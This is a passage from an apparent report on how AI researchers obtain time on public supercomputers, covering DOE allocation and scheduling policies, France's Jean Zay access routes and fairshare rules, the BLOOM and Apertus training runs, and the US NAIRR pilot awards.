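Argonne has a similar rule, though ALCF's *Pullback Policy* provides for a discussion with each project's leaders before any cut. ALCC introduced its own reductions for 2026. On 1 March 2027, projects that have used less than a quarter of their hours will lose half of their remaining hours, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*. Project leaders can ask for an exemption.

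Frontier is more lenient towards projects that use their hours early. They can keep running jobs after using up their award, but the scheduler ranks those jobs as if they had been submitted 30 days later, or a year later once the project has used more than 125% of its award. Exploratory teams tend to start slowly, so they gain little from this.

### How priority for large jobs worked on Mira

Argonne published a detailed record of a similar policy on Mira, an earlier machine with 49,152 nodes and no GPUs. In *Experience and Practice of Batch Scheduling on Leadership Supercomputers at Argonne*, Allcock, Rich and colleagues analysed 283,385 jobs from April 2013 to January 2017. Every 15 seconds, Mira's scheduler raised the priority of each waiting job by

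(W² / T³) × (N / 49,152) × project weight

where W is the time the job has been eligible to run, T is the time it requested and N is the number of nodes. The scheduler counted T as at least one hour and at most 12. Doubling the nodes doubled the gain, while halving the requested time within that range multiplied it by eight.

Argonne also confined small jobs longer than six hours to a third of the machine, because they could block large jobs for a long time.

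| Type of job | Average nodes | Average run | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (about 20% of the machine or more) | 13,530 | 3.5 hours | 77 hours |
| Small, up to 6 hours requested | 1,080 | 1.2 hours | 13 hours |
| Small, more than 6 hours requested | 1,253 | 6.9 hours | 77 hours |

Large jobs, which consumed over 60% of all the computing time, still waited for days. On average, though, they waited no longer than small jobs of more than six hours, which needed less than a tenth as many nodes. Even the short jobs, which did best, waited about ten times as long as they ran.

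These averages suggest that splitting a long run into shorter jobs could save time on Mira. A small ten-hour job would have waited about 77 hours, while two five-hour jobs run one after the other would have waited about 25 hours in total. The comparison is rough because the jobs in each group came from different projects and a few very long waits can raise an average.

In 2015 one person submitted more than 20,000 small jobs over about three months, all at the lowest priority, and Allcock and colleagues found no sign that they delayed anyone in the higher-priority queues. But when another person submitted 48 large jobs in April 2016, average waits rose for large jobs, long small jobs and low-priority work. The small jobs were affected more than the large ones.

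Argonne also changed its formula to discourage one kind of experiment loop, debugging at scale. Some users ran a short job on many nodes, read the result and submitted another. Because these jobs were short and large, they reached the front of the queue quickly, and the scheduler had to empty a big part of the machine for each one. The one-hour minimum for T slowed them down.

The expiry of unused hours also lengthened the queue for everyone, because teams hoarded their hours and then rushed to use them at the end of the year. Argonne responded by letting projects run large jobs at normal priority during the third quarter until they had used twice their award. This rewarded teams that had used their hours early and still had large jobs to run.

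### Open language models on Summit

INCITE has supported language-model research when the work was large enough. In 2022 a team from Mila (an AI institute in Montreal), LAION (a German non-profit that publishes open datasets) and EleutherAI (a non-profit research group) won time on Summit, Frontier's predecessor at Oak Ridge. With the company Together, they used it to train RedPajama-INCITE, a family of open models with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained the smaller model on 800 billion tokens and the larger on 1 trillion. According to Together's 2023 announcement, they used 3,072 V100 GPUs, or 512 of Summit's 4,608 nodes.

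*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes two difficulties with Summit. The machine used IBM Power9 processors, and recent versions of the training library PyTorch had no ready-made build for them, so the team had to compile its own software. The V100s also lacked support for bfloat16, the number format commonly used to train large models. The team used an older 16-bit format instead and had to lower the learning rate, which may have affected how well the models trained.

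Pretraining suited an INCITE award because the team could decide the model sizes, dataset and number of tokens in advance. The software work would be a heavy burden for a group that wanted only a few short fine-tuning runs. Frontier has a milder version of the same problem because it uses AMD GPUs, and much machine-learning software is released first for Nvidia GPUs.

### Work that fits nowhere else

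The centres defend favouring large jobs by arguing that other machines can run small jobs, while very few can run the largest. Katherine Riley, director of science for Argonne's facility, describes INCITE awards as "substantially larger than available elsewhere" in OLCF's *INCITE 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). Without priority for size, large jobs might hardly run at all. Allcock and colleagues point out that if a centre scheduled jobs only to keep nodes busy, a job that needed the whole machine would start only when nothing else was waiting. Argonne accepted lower utilisation on Mira to prevent this.

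Cost also supports the argument. The fast network between nodes is much of what distinguishes these machines, and a fine-tuning run on one node doesn't use it. Giving such runs priority on Frontier would waste the most expensive part of the system.

This is a good reason to send small experiments elsewhere if researchers have somewhere else to go, but the typical academic in the 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues had four GPUs. The argument also applies poorly to projects that are large in total but proceed in small steps, such as several hundred fine-tuning runs that each depend on the last. Such a project may need more hours than a university can provide, even though no single run would use a fifth of Frontier.

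### Changes for AI users by late 2026

The Department of Energy's biggest recent commitment to AI is the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. It began with more than $320 million in awards in December 2025 (insideHPC, *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*, 2025) and had 297 projects by October 2026 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Both the programme and the AI projects that OLCF (2026) highlighted among the 2026 INCITE awards emphasise applying AI to science. One of those INCITE projects received a million node-hours on Aurora for models of materials.

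Access has changed less. ALCC no longer requires a preliminary proposal and now lets projects request up to three years. INCITE asks applicants whether their work has a substantial AI component and whether they need unusual services such as on-demand or near-real-time computing. Answers to the second question could help the centres measure demand for immediate starts, which Allcock and colleagues described as almost in direct conflict with very large jobs. Applicants can also request small amounts of time on Argonne's AI Testbed, a set of experimental machines. Argonne also runs a service that lets users query models without starting a job.

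INCITE no longer offers Argonne's Polaris, a smaller machine with Nvidia GPUs, where the median award in 2026 was 150,000 node-hours. Applicants for 2027 could choose only Frontier or Aurora, where the median awards were 700,000 and 780,000.

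## Jean Zay: year-round applications for AI researchers

Researchers can apply for computing time on Jean Zay, France's main national supercomputer for AI, on any day of the year and may receive it within weeks. The machine is in Orsay, near Paris, at IDRIS, the computing centre of the national research organisation CNRS. GENCI pays for it and sets the rules for allocating its computing time.

In March 2018 the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani published a report on AI that called for a supercomputer designed for the field. The research ministry then asked GENCI to give AI researchers access to powerful machines. GENCI was already preparing to buy a new simulation machine for IDRIS, so it added the AI researchers' needs to that tender. Jean Zay opened in 2019 to both simulation and AI researchers, which GENCI describes as uncommon in Europe at the time.

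AI researchers could apply for time on Jean Zay through a lighter process called dynamic access. *Access Jean Zay*, a guide from the IPSL group of climate laboratories, describes the 2021 rules. People developing AI algorithms could get up to 10,000 GPU-hours for a year, and researchers in other fields with small needs could apply for six-month preparatory awards. In January 2022 GENCI opened dynamic access to every field and extended it to all three national centres, according to its *New allocation campaign* (2022). By then the limit was 50,000 GPU-hours.

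### Two routes to an award

Applicants fill in one online form, which assigns them to a route according to the hours they request. Under GENCI's access rules of May 2023, *Modalités d'accès aux ressources nationales*, requests for up to 50,000 GPU-hours and 500,000 processor core-hours go to dynamic access, and larger ones go to regular access. The limits apply to the total across the three centres, according to IDCS's university guide, *GENCI national clusters*.

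GENCI counts GPU-hours in units of the V100, an older Nvidia GPU. One hour on an A100 counts as two, so 50,000 GPU-hours equal 25,000 hours on A100s, enough to run almost three of them continuously for a year. The 96-run sparse autoencoder sweep described earlier, which takes 15,000 A100 hours or less, would fit in one dynamic award.

For regular access, teams apply by early February for hours that start in May, or by late August for hours that start in November. Experts from one of eleven subject committees assess the proposal, an evaluation committee suggests a number of hours, and an allocation committee chaired by GENCI decides. GENCI tells applicants the result about a week before the hours begin. A team that applies just before the February deadline waits about three months for its hours, but missing that deadline by a day extends the wait to nearly nine months.

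The head of the computing centre decides on applications for dynamic access and can ask a committee expert for advice. GENCI says an award takes a few days to a few weeks, while IDRIS's director says it takes a few days (Lavallee, 2024, slides, *Nouvelle offre de services pour l’hébergement de moyens informatiques*).

| | Dynamic access | Regular access |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 50,000 V100-equivalent GPU-hours | More than 50,000 |
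| When to apply | Any day | By early February or late August |
| Who decides | Head of the computing centre | Expert committees, then GENCI's allocation committee |
| From application to award | A few days to a few weeks | Two to three months from the deadline |
| Length of award | One year | One year |

These terms were still current in late 2025. Lechantre (2025), in *Au service de la recherche scientifique*, reports the same GPU-hour limit and two rounds a year, and says that researchers can get a dynamic award "in a few clicks and a few days". Lechantre adds that one person can hold at most two dynamic awards, and they must be for different topics.

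The lighter review is proportionate to the value of the awards. GENCI valued a V100 hour at 36 euro cents at the end of 2022, so a full dynamic award was worth about €18,000. Months of committee work would be hard to justify for that sum. INCITE's slower review covers awards that typically have at least 40 times as many GPU-hours, on newer chips.

Dynamic access also lets students apply in their own name. The 2023 rules allowed doctoral students, and master's students on a laboratory internship, to lead dynamic projects in AI. In other fields, the leader had to be a permanent researcher, an engineer or a postdoctoral researcher. GENCI's *Annual Report* for 2025 describes dynamic access as open to both groups of students, without limiting them to AI. According to IPSL, a master's student who stays on for a doctorate has to make a new request.

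### Starting before a regular award

A team that needs more than 50,000 GPU-hours can ask for a bridging award at the end of the form, so that it doesn't have to wait until May or November to start. This award gives the team dynamic access while the committees consider the larger request. It lasts up to six months and ends when the regular award begins. If the committees reject the request, the bridging award becomes an ordinary dynamic award and runs for one year from its original start date.

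A team moving from a dynamic award to a regular one can use the same arrangement if it stays on the same machine and processor type. This lets the team start with small experiments and apply for a larger award once it has early results.

Teams that use up a dynamic award early have fewer options than regular projects. They can ask for extra hours at any time, but GENCI expects such requests to be exceptional and to add only a few per cent. They can't ask to renew until two months before the year ends, so a project that uses all its hours in the first three months could wait seven more before applying again. Regular projects can ask for a substantial addition halfway through, and GENCI sets aside a quarter of each round for these requests.

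### Getting an account

An award gives a project hours, but each person on the project also needs an account on the machine. *Jean-Zay access procedure*, a user-written guide from jean-zay-doc, estimates that the whole process takes about three weeks. The forms take less than an hour. For a request under 10,000 GPU-hours, the guide suggests describing the project in three to five lines.

Applicants spend most of the time getting signatures and waiting for IDRIS. The head of the laboratory has to sign both the project form and the account form, and the laboratory's computer security officer also has to sign the account form. Finding the right people takes a day or two for each form. IDRIS sends a login about a week after the paperwork is complete, then takes another two or three days to register the network address from which the user will connect. The guide still gives the old 10,000-hour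 limit, so some of its timings may be out of date.

Some users also have to pass a security check, which adds one to two months. They submit a description of their project and a CV that accounts for every gap since their last degree. IPSL says the wait is normally about three weeks for French nationals but may be several months for people of other nationalities.

A foreign postdoctoral researcher could therefore join a project that received its hours in a week but be unable to log in for a season. For them, dynamic access may be no faster than applying for regular access in February. GENCI can award hours before a centre has approved every user, so a two-month check could also take up a sixth of a one-year award. For years, users have asked for a single check that all three national centres would accept. IDRIS has agreed in principle, but in 2025 the change was only partly in place.

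### How past use affects priority

Dynamic and regular projects wait in the same kind of batch queue. Jean Zay's fairshare system compares a project's recent use with the size of its award, and past use loses half its weight every 14 days. Projects that have recently used a lot relative to their award can still run jobs, but at lower priority.

Small experiments use less of an allocation on Jean Zay than on Frontier, where every job is charged for whole nodes. On Jean Zay, a one-GPU job is charged only for the hours it runs on that GPU, according to IDRIS (2022). Jobs that span several nodes are charged for those nodes in full. Jean Zay also has a separate class of jobs for debugging (Quantum AI Lab, *Using Jean Zay*).

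A project may use up to 125% of its award, after which it can submit no more jobs. The extra 25% is meant for periods when the machine has spare capacity. This arrangement replaced an older system of separate bonus jobs, which GENCI and the three centres agreed to drop, according to CINES's *Metamorphosis of the bonus mode*.

### Four idle months, then a burst

Suppose a doctoral student receives 50,000 V100-hours and spends the first four months writing code and studying other people's results. The student then wants to run experiments on 32 V100s around the clock, which would use 768 GPU-hours a day, compared with 137 if the award were spread evenly over the year.

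With a 14-day half-life, a project that starts with no recent use and runs at r GPU-hours a day for t days has this much use counted against it:

counted use = r × (14 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/14))

For a project that has spent its award evenly for many months, the last bracket is close to 1 and the total settles at about 2,770 hours. The scheduler also considers other factors, but in a simplified model, a project has raised priority while its counted use is below 2,770 hours and lowered priority once it is above.

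After four idle months, the student's earlier use no longer counts, but the burst passes 2,770 hours in only four days. If the project had run at an even pace and then paused, it would have had about two days of raised priority after a two-week pause and about three after a four-week pause, so most of the benefit of being idle comes in the first month.

If the burst lasts two weeks, the counted total reaches about 7,760 hours, nearly three times the even level. The project would then need about three weeks without computing to return to that level. The rule suits a researcher who runs experiments for a few days and then stops to study the results, but it is harder on someone who has prepared for months and needs several weeks of heavy use.

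The student has not lost any hours yet. At 768 hours a day, the whole award would last 65 days and the 12,500 extra hours another 16. But using all 50,000 hours in the remaining eight months means averaging about 206 a day, 50% more than the even pace. Much of that work would run at reduced priority on a machine short of capacity.

Hours left unused at the end of the year expire. GENCI encourages teams to return hours early so that other projects can use them, but only future hours can be reassigned. In GENCI's example, a project with 12 million hours has used 4 million by the middle of the year and expects to use 4 million more. It can return 2 million hours. The other 2 million are lost because the centre had reserved them for the project in the first half of the year.

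GENCI can also count unused hours against a team at renewal. Lechantre warns that a project may have trouble with its next application if it neither explains the shortfall nor returns hours in time. The TGCC, another of the three national centres, has a stricter rule. After an e-mail warning, it deducts 30 days' worth of hours from any project more than 60 days behind schedule, according to CEA's *Project accounting*. The student's project would have lost about 4,100 hours there.

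GENCI has begun testing Strategic Allocations, a different arrangement for much larger bursts of computing. Each gives a project hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours on Jean Zay's newest GPUs over two or three months. GENCI chose six regular projects for the trial, including one that trained a model for identifying who is speaking in a recording and another that trained a set of language models with 1 billion to 15 billion parameters. The awards are for work of national strategic interest, so few exploratory projects would qualify. BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, also had a fixed period on Jean Zay.

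### More applicants than GPUs

According to Lechantre, 1,050 of the 1,201 AI projects that began on GENCI's machines in 2024 used the dynamic route, compared with 334 projects in all other fields combined.

The number of AI projects has also grown quickly. GENCI (2024) counted more than 1,000 in 2023, and its review of 2025 counted 1,693 on Jean Zay and Adastra, a national machine in Montpellier. The committee for AI research handled 1,198 of these, and the other 495 applied AI to fields such as biology and physics. Companies ran 12% of the projects on GENCI's GPUs and received 21% of the hours. Like academics, they receive hours on the condition that they publish their results.

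GENCI has expanded Jean Zay four times. The latest extension, inaugurated in May 2025, had a €40 million budget and added 1,456 H100 GPUs. Even so, GENCI reports that demand for Jean Zay reached about five times the supply in 2025.

Other figures suggest a smaller shortage. In the *Annual Report*, the director of IDRIS puts demand for the new extension at two to three times its capacity. The report gives total requests across the three centres as 171 million GPU-hours. According to GENCI's review, AI projects received nearly 100 million GPU-hours, or 80% of the total, so GENCI awarded about 125 million in all. If both figures use the same units, applicants asked for only about 1.4 times what they received. The chair of the evaluation committee likewise writes that GENCI met the vast majority of requests. The fivefold figure may describe the most sought-after parts of Jean Zay, or a busy period,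 but GENCI doesn't explain how it calculated that figure.

In GENCI's 2025 user survey, 99% of respondents said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the service. GENCI does not say how many people answered, and a survey of users leaves out people who failed to get an award or gave up waiting for an account. Satisfied users may still have waited days for each job.

### Why half the AI hours went unused

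In 2025 the AI committee's projects received 74 million GPU-hours but used only 36 million, which seems odd for a machine with so many applicants.

The dates of the awards could account for much of the gap. GENCI's wording suggests that the 74 million hours went to projects that started during 2025, most of which would still have been running at the end of the year. By 31 December, a project that started in May would have had eight of its twelve months, and one that started in November would have had two. If the May and November rounds were equal in size and every project used its hours evenly, regular projects would have used 42% of their hours. Dynamic projects, which started throughout the year, would have used about half. Together they would have used 31 to 37 million hours, a range that includes the 36 million GENCI reports.

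But the 36 million may be all the hours the AI projects used in 2025, including hours awarded in 2024. Requests for GPU time rose from 140 million hours in 2024, according to GENCI, to 171 million in 2025. If the AI committee's awards grew at the same rate, they were about 61 million hours in 2024. Projects that used their hours evenly would then have used about 66 million in 2025. In that case, award dates would explain only 8 million of the 38 million unused hours.

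In 2024, projects under the committee for theoretical and plasma physics used 80% of their GPU-hours and 114% of their processor hours, according to Lechantre. They apply in the same rounds as AI projects, so if award dates alone halved the figure for AI, physics should show a similar effect. The difference suggests another cause, although GENCI may have counted the two fields differently and the figures come from different years.

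Part of the shortfall may come from new hardware. GENCI's *Annual Report* describes the H100 extension as fully operational only in December 2025, seven months after its inauguration. Projects with hours on those GPUs may have had to start slowly.

Teams may also request more hours than they need, because a short form can get them up to 50,000 GPU-hours free, while a team that asks for too little can add only a few per cent later. GENCI tells applicants to request only what they need and can raise unused hours at renewal, but a student who expects to leave within the year has little reason to worry about that. Exploratory teams may also overestimate in good faith. Lechantre lists staffing problems, software bugs and poor estimates as reasons for under-use. Argonne found that its discretionary projects left hours unused because they were exploratory, and most of the French AI projects are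 small awards of a similar kind. But GENCI has not published separate usage figures for dynamic and regular AI projects, so it is unclear whether the small awards are responsible.

Queues might have kept teams from using hours they wanted, especially for iterative work. In the earlier three-month example, the researcher with a 12-hour wait used only a third of the budget. If Jean Zay's queues were that long, they could cause a shortfall of this size even among teams that had estimated their needs correctly.

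Measured queue times on Jean Zay would help to test this, but IDRIS keeps its operating reports on a website open only to its users. Public sources give a good idea of how long it takes to win an award, but not of how long a job then waits to start.

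## BLOOM: training a language model in a fixed window

In 2022 BigScience, an open collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, had exclusive use of part of the Jean Zay supercomputer for 18 weeks. It used the time to train BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

GENCI granted the project 52 nodes, each with eight A100 GPUs. BigScience kept four nodes as spares and trained on the other 48. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) puts the budget for those 48 nodes at 1,161,216 GPU-hours. Training began on 11 March 2022 and lasted about three and a half months. It used 1,082,990 GPU-hours, according to *BLOOM* (2022), the main paper on the model. That equals about 43 full dynamic awards and was worth roughly €780,000 at GENCI's late-2022 price.

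### An earlier run in the ordinary queue

Before BLOOM, in the summer of 2021, BigScience trained a 13-billion-parameter model on Jean Zay without a reservation, in jobs of up to 20 hours. The scheduler often forecast a three-day wait. Most jobs started within several hours, but some waited 30 hours. When a job ended early on 8 August, nobody had queued the next one, and when someone did, the forecast start was more than three days away.

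The team then submitted jobs in long sequences, which removed most of the delay until a faulty node or a script error broke the sequence. It finished in about five weeks, partly because the machine was less busy during the August holidays. These wait times are one of the few public records of Jean Zay's queue, but they predate most of the growth in AI projects.

### From hours to a model size

Le Scao and colleagues worked backwards from the budget. They assumed that each GPU would perform 100 trillion useful operations a second, about a third of its peak. After a margin for downtime, this came to about 3.9 × 10²³ operations. At six operations per parameter per token,

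parameters = operations / (6 × tokens)

The team wanted to train on at least 300 to 400 billion tokens so that the data would include enough text in the rarer languages. That limited the model to about 160 to 200 billion parameters. The team trained the final model on 366 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 177 billion parameters.

The scaling laws the team used, which predict how performance improves with size and data, pointed to a model with 392 billion parameters trained on 165 billion tokens. Revised laws published during the run pointed to 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. BigScience could not change the model's size without starting again, so it trained for an extra 25 billion tokens on repeated text, which takes about a week at the run's usual speed. Le Scao and colleagues doubt that they could have followed the revised laws anyway, because they had too little good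 multilingual text.

The fixed window also affected smaller decisions. BigScience had planned to start with 16 text sequences per training step and increase the number gradually, but with 16 the GPUs ran at about a tenth of the speed they reached with 192, so it started with 192. The team also had to decide in advance how quickly to lower the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. It chose a schedule of 410 billion tokens in case the hours allowed that much training, but training ended before the rate reached its minimum.

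### Testing the design on small models

The team did not have enough computing time to compare designs at full size, so it ran most tests on models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on at least 112 billion tokens. It measured each model's average accuracy on 27 language tasks, where random guessing would score 33.3%.

| Choice | Size tested | Results | Used in BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall architecture and training objective | 6.7 billion | Predicting the next token with a decoder-only model did best immediately after pretraining | Decoder-only |
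| How the model tracks word order | 1.3 billion | No method 41.2%, learned 41.7%, rotary 41.5%, ALiBi 43.7% | ALiBi |
| Activation function, a formula applied inside each layer | 1.3 billion | GELU 42.8%, SwiGLU 43.0% | GELU |
| Extra normalisation step after the input layer | 1.3 billion | Without 43.5%, with 42.2% | With |
| Source of English text | 1.3 billion | The Pile 42.8%, C4 42.8%, OSCAR 41.7% | A mix of curated and web text |
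| Languages, tested on English tasks | 1.3 billion | English only 41.7%, 13 languages 38.6% | 46 languages |

Training the nine 1.3-billion-parameter models that produced these results would take about 30,000 GPU-hours at the speed assumed for the main run, less than 3% of that run's budget. But a single 112-billion-token test would take about 2,400 GPU-hours, most of the 3,024 GPU-hour award in the earlier example.

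BigScience also trained models of 0.3 to 6 billion parameters to see how performance changed with size in each language. It then timed 20 configurations of the full-sized model. It chose a 70-layer configuration from the three best, partly because that one ran 3% faster than an 82-layer alternative.

### Decisions without a full test

The normalisation step lowered the test score, but BigScience kept it because of an earlier failure. The team had spent several months trying to train a 104-billion-parameter model but could not keep it stable, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. The step had made those runs more stable. For BLOOM, the team also switched to bfloat16, which can represent much larger values than the format in the failed runs. The new format might have been enough by itself, but finding out would have taken another very large run, so BigScience used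 both.

The BLOOM team chose GELU because SwiGLU, though slightly more accurate, seemed slower. Later tests showed that most of the slowdown came from a layer size poorly suited to the GPUs. Le Scao and colleagues recommend SwiGLU for future models.

The team did not test other options, including different optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the parameters) and attention mechanisms. Le Scao and colleagues explain that training costs ruled out an exhaustive search. BigScience also excluded mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, because there was no widely used software for training them at scale on GPUs.

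The team checked the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, with a test that took less compute than a training run. They counted how many tokens it made from each word and aimed to stay within 10 percentage points of tokenisers built for a single language. This helped to catch bad splits but could not show how the choice of tokeniser would affect the finished model.

Small models may also have been a poor guide to a large one. Other researchers found that models above 6.7 billion parameters develop unusually large activations in a few places. *BLOOM* acknowledges that this casts doubt on extrapolating from models with 1.3 billion parameters.

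### What the reservation could not prevent

BigScience had the nodes to itself, but Slurm still stopped every job after 100 hours. According to *tr11 176B ML*, BigScience's technical notes for the run, the program saved a checkpoint and exited ten minutes before the limit, and the next job in the sequence took over. Because no other project could take the nodes, the team could cancel its waiting jobs, edit the script and resubmit them without losing its place.

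One or two GPUs failed each week. The team needed the spare nodes because it had divided the training across exactly 384 GPUs, or 48 nodes, and could not continue with fewer. BigScience first saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about eight hours at the full batch size. After a crash destroyed a few hours of work, it decided to save every three hours instead. Each failure then erased an average of an hour and a half of training, so two a week would waste less than 2% of the time, plus the time needed to restart.

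A bug in the code that loaded the training data froze the run, and the team also had trouble with disk space. These problems caused longer interruptions, of five to ten hours. The GPUs had a dedicated network for exchanging data with each other, but they shared their storage system with Jean Zay's other users.

People also had to monitor the run. An hourly script e-mailed an alert if no job was running or scheduled. Slurm did not let team members stop each other's jobs, so the developers made the program check for a particular file before each step. Anyone on the team could create that file to make the program save its work and exit. Hugging Face, an AI company, assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to BigScience and paid for the infrastructure other than computing time on Jean Zay.

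BLOOM finished its first pass through the data on 28 June. On 4 July the team moved to 24 nodes, which required a new tool to rearrange the checkpoint for half as many GPUs. The conversion took about 50 minutes.

### Before and after the main run

The main run made good use of its reservation. At the speed recorded in late June, training on 366 billion tokens would take about 975,000 GPU-hours, or 90% of the hours used. The rest went to things such as slower early steps, checkpoints and downtime.

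Much of the project's computing happened outside the final training run. *BLOOM* estimates that this run produced about 37% of the emissions from BigScience's computing on Jean Zay, while intermediate training runs, evaluation and other work produced 63%. If emissions were roughly proportional to computing, the other work needed about 1.7 times as much computing as the final run. The design experiments had to finish before the reservation began, so it did little to help them.

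Later work was done in smaller jobs. Every 10,000 steps, the team evaluated the model on 29 tasks, which took about 20 hours on a single A100. After pretraining, BigScience fine-tuned BLOOM to follow instructions on 13 billion tokens, less than 4% of the number used in pretraining. Performance stopped improving after 1 to 6 billion tokens. A team that checked its results during fine-tuning could have stopped early and used the remaining hours for another experiment.

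### Would a reservation suit alignment research?

Few alignment experiments need hundreds of GPUs for months, as BLOOM did, because BLOOM was a project to build a model. The closest match would be a study that deliberately introduces a behaviour during pretraining and tracks it in a large model. Researchers could plan the main run in advance, but they would need smaller tests first, and the behaviour might develop differently at full size.

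Other researchers can also use the results of a large run without repeating it. BigScience released intermediate checkpoints, which let them study how a behaviour develops during training. But BLOOM's weights take up 329 gigabytes, so holding the whole model in GPU memory requires at least five 80-gigabyte GPUs, even for an activation edit that lasts a few seconds.

A reservation is less efficient for small experiments that depend on each other. With no queue, the researcher in the earlier three-month example could complete four of the two-hour, eight-GPU runs in a working day and leave a fifth running overnight. That is 315 runs over 63 working days, five times as many as with a 12-hour wait. But the GPUs would be busy for only ten hours a day. A centre that charges for idle time in reservations, as NERSC does, would deduct 12,096 GPU-hours from the researcher's allocation, although the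 runs would use only 5,040. Several researchers sharing the reservation could fill some of the gaps.

### Apertus and a cluster that could grow

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) used a more flexible arrangement for the Apertus model family. The project had a CSCS grant on the Alps supercomputer, according to *Apertus* (2025). Large-scale pretraining ran from March to early August 2025, first for the 70-billion-parameter model and then for the 8-billion-parameter one. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model took about three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours. At its peak the project used 4,096 GPUs.

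CSCS created a separate cluster within Alps for the Swiss AI Initiative, the national programme behind Apertus, and staff could move nodes in or out of it by hand. They enlarged it to help the Apertus team meet its release deadline. When other urgent work occupied most of Alps, they could keep enough nodes in the cluster for training to continue. The team adjusted how it divided the model among GPUs to suit the number available. As with BLOOM, training ran as a chain of time-limited jobs.

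Flexibility made the schedule harder to predict. Work on entries for the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award, competed with Apertus for the machine. A storm also interrupted the lake-water cooling system, and a fixed reservation could not have prevented that. Coles and colleagues advise planners to leave time for such events.

A separate cluster helped CSCS engineers diagnose faults, because they could change system settings without disturbing other users. Early runs varied greatly in speed, partly because unrelated jobs slowed the shared storage. A bug in the operating system also often crashed nodes. Training became much steadier after the engineers moved the data to faster storage and fixed or worked around the software faults.

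The work after pretraining was more iterative, and software became the bottleneck. For reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by generating answers and receiving scores for them, the team had to combine several fast-changing programs. Some faults were also hard to find in small tests. One conflict between programs had a 0.6% chance of occurring at small scale but about a 78% chance on 256 nodes. Building a new version of the software environment could take eight to ten hours, so even with nodes available, the team might test only one change a day. CSCS responded by automating the builds and tests.

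## The NAIRR pilot: start-up, research and sandbox awards

Researchers in the United States can apply for free computing time through two National Science Foundation (NSF) programmes. ACCESS serves every field of science, while the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot is for projects that involve AI. NSF launched the pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and private partners. The pilot offers time on publicly funded machines, along with cloud credits, models and software from companies.

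Since 2024 the pilot has doubled the length of its research awards and added a quick route for small tests. But a team moving from a small award to a large one may still have to stop work for weeks or months between the two.

### ACCESS tiers

ACCESS requires more paperwork for larger awards. Its three smaller tiers, Explore, Discover and Accelerate, provide up to 400,000, 1.5 million and 3 million credits respectively, according to ACCESS's *Use credits*. Larger projects apply for Maximize awards, which ACCESS grants directly as time on particular machines.

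A credit is worth about one hour on one processor core, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, and a GPU-hour uses more credits. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists a rate of 32 units for an hour on about half an A100 at Jetstream2, a research cloud at Indiana University. If one credit were exchanged for one unit, an Explore award would cover 12,500 such hours, or about 6,250 hours on a whole A100.

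ACCESS issues only half the credits at the start and releases the rest after a progress report. At that rate, an Explore project would begin with about 3,125 GPU-hours, slightly more than the 3,024 in the earlier three-month example. The split limits how many credits a stalled project can tie up. The progress report is also a natural time for a team to ask for more, because it can attach the report to a request for a higher tier.

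### From six months to a year

The first NAIRR call, in early 2024, covered topics unusually close to alignment research. NAIRR Pilot staff asked for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, such as making models more interpretable and ensuring that they satisfy safety guarantees. Staff expected projects to finish within six months and referred longer ones to other programmes.

When NSF announced the pilot's first 35 projects in May 2024, the agency's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said reviewers had judged 50 positively but there were not enough resources for them all, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. About 30% of the projects that passed review did not receive resources.

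The next call, which opened that month, extended awards to 12 months and covered many more subjects. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) lists AI safety as now one of several focus areas, alongside cancer treatment, agriculture and manufacturing. By September 2025 the list of focus areas no longer named AI safety, but it included methods that improve "AI interpretability, security and trust". An interpretability project fits that wording directly. A team studying deception would have to present its work as research on security or trust, or compete with a project outside the focus areas, which NAIRR considers after those within them.

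### The current awards

| Award | Longest duration | Size | Application | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 3 months, on one resource | Capped | Online form and an optional page | Within 2 weeks |
| Research | 12 months | No defined upper limit | Up to 3 pages, plus a CV and references | Within 3 months |
| Deep partnership | Varies by partner | Varies by partner | Similar to a research proposal | Varies by partner |

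NAIRR had introduced start-up awards and deep partnerships by September 2025. Start-up awards are for learning to use a machine, setting up software and measuring how long experiments take. Deep partnerships are closer collaborations with a company or centre on topics that interest it. NAIRR also has a separate route for university courses. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* of 2024 gives no upper limit for research awards, but large requests aren't guaranteed to be granted. If a machine is too full, NAIRR moves the project to other machines and gives it whatever capacity they have left.

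For all three awards, the project leader and every other user must work through an eligible organisation in the United States. Universities and non-profits are eligible, as are start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Most of the resources are open to people of any citizenship. Applicants need an institutional e-mail address, which would exclude researchers with no affiliation. Graduate students can apply with a letter from a faculty adviser, according to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), an article by Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software.

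NAIRR supplies no money for the research itself, so salaries have to come from elsewhere. Teams must publish their results openly.

According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities*, sandboxes are isolated environments for trying things out, and they went live on 20 January 2026. A webinar described in ACCESS's *Exploring the NAIRR Pilot Portal Sandboxes* covered three of them. One grew out of a course and demonstrates how to recognize handwritten or printed numbers in images. Another teaches biomedical data management, and the third contains a catalogue of datasets, including some on water and terrain. These sandboxes could help a newcomer learn how NAIRR works, but none is designed for experiments on a language model's internals.

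### What reviewers want from an exploratory project

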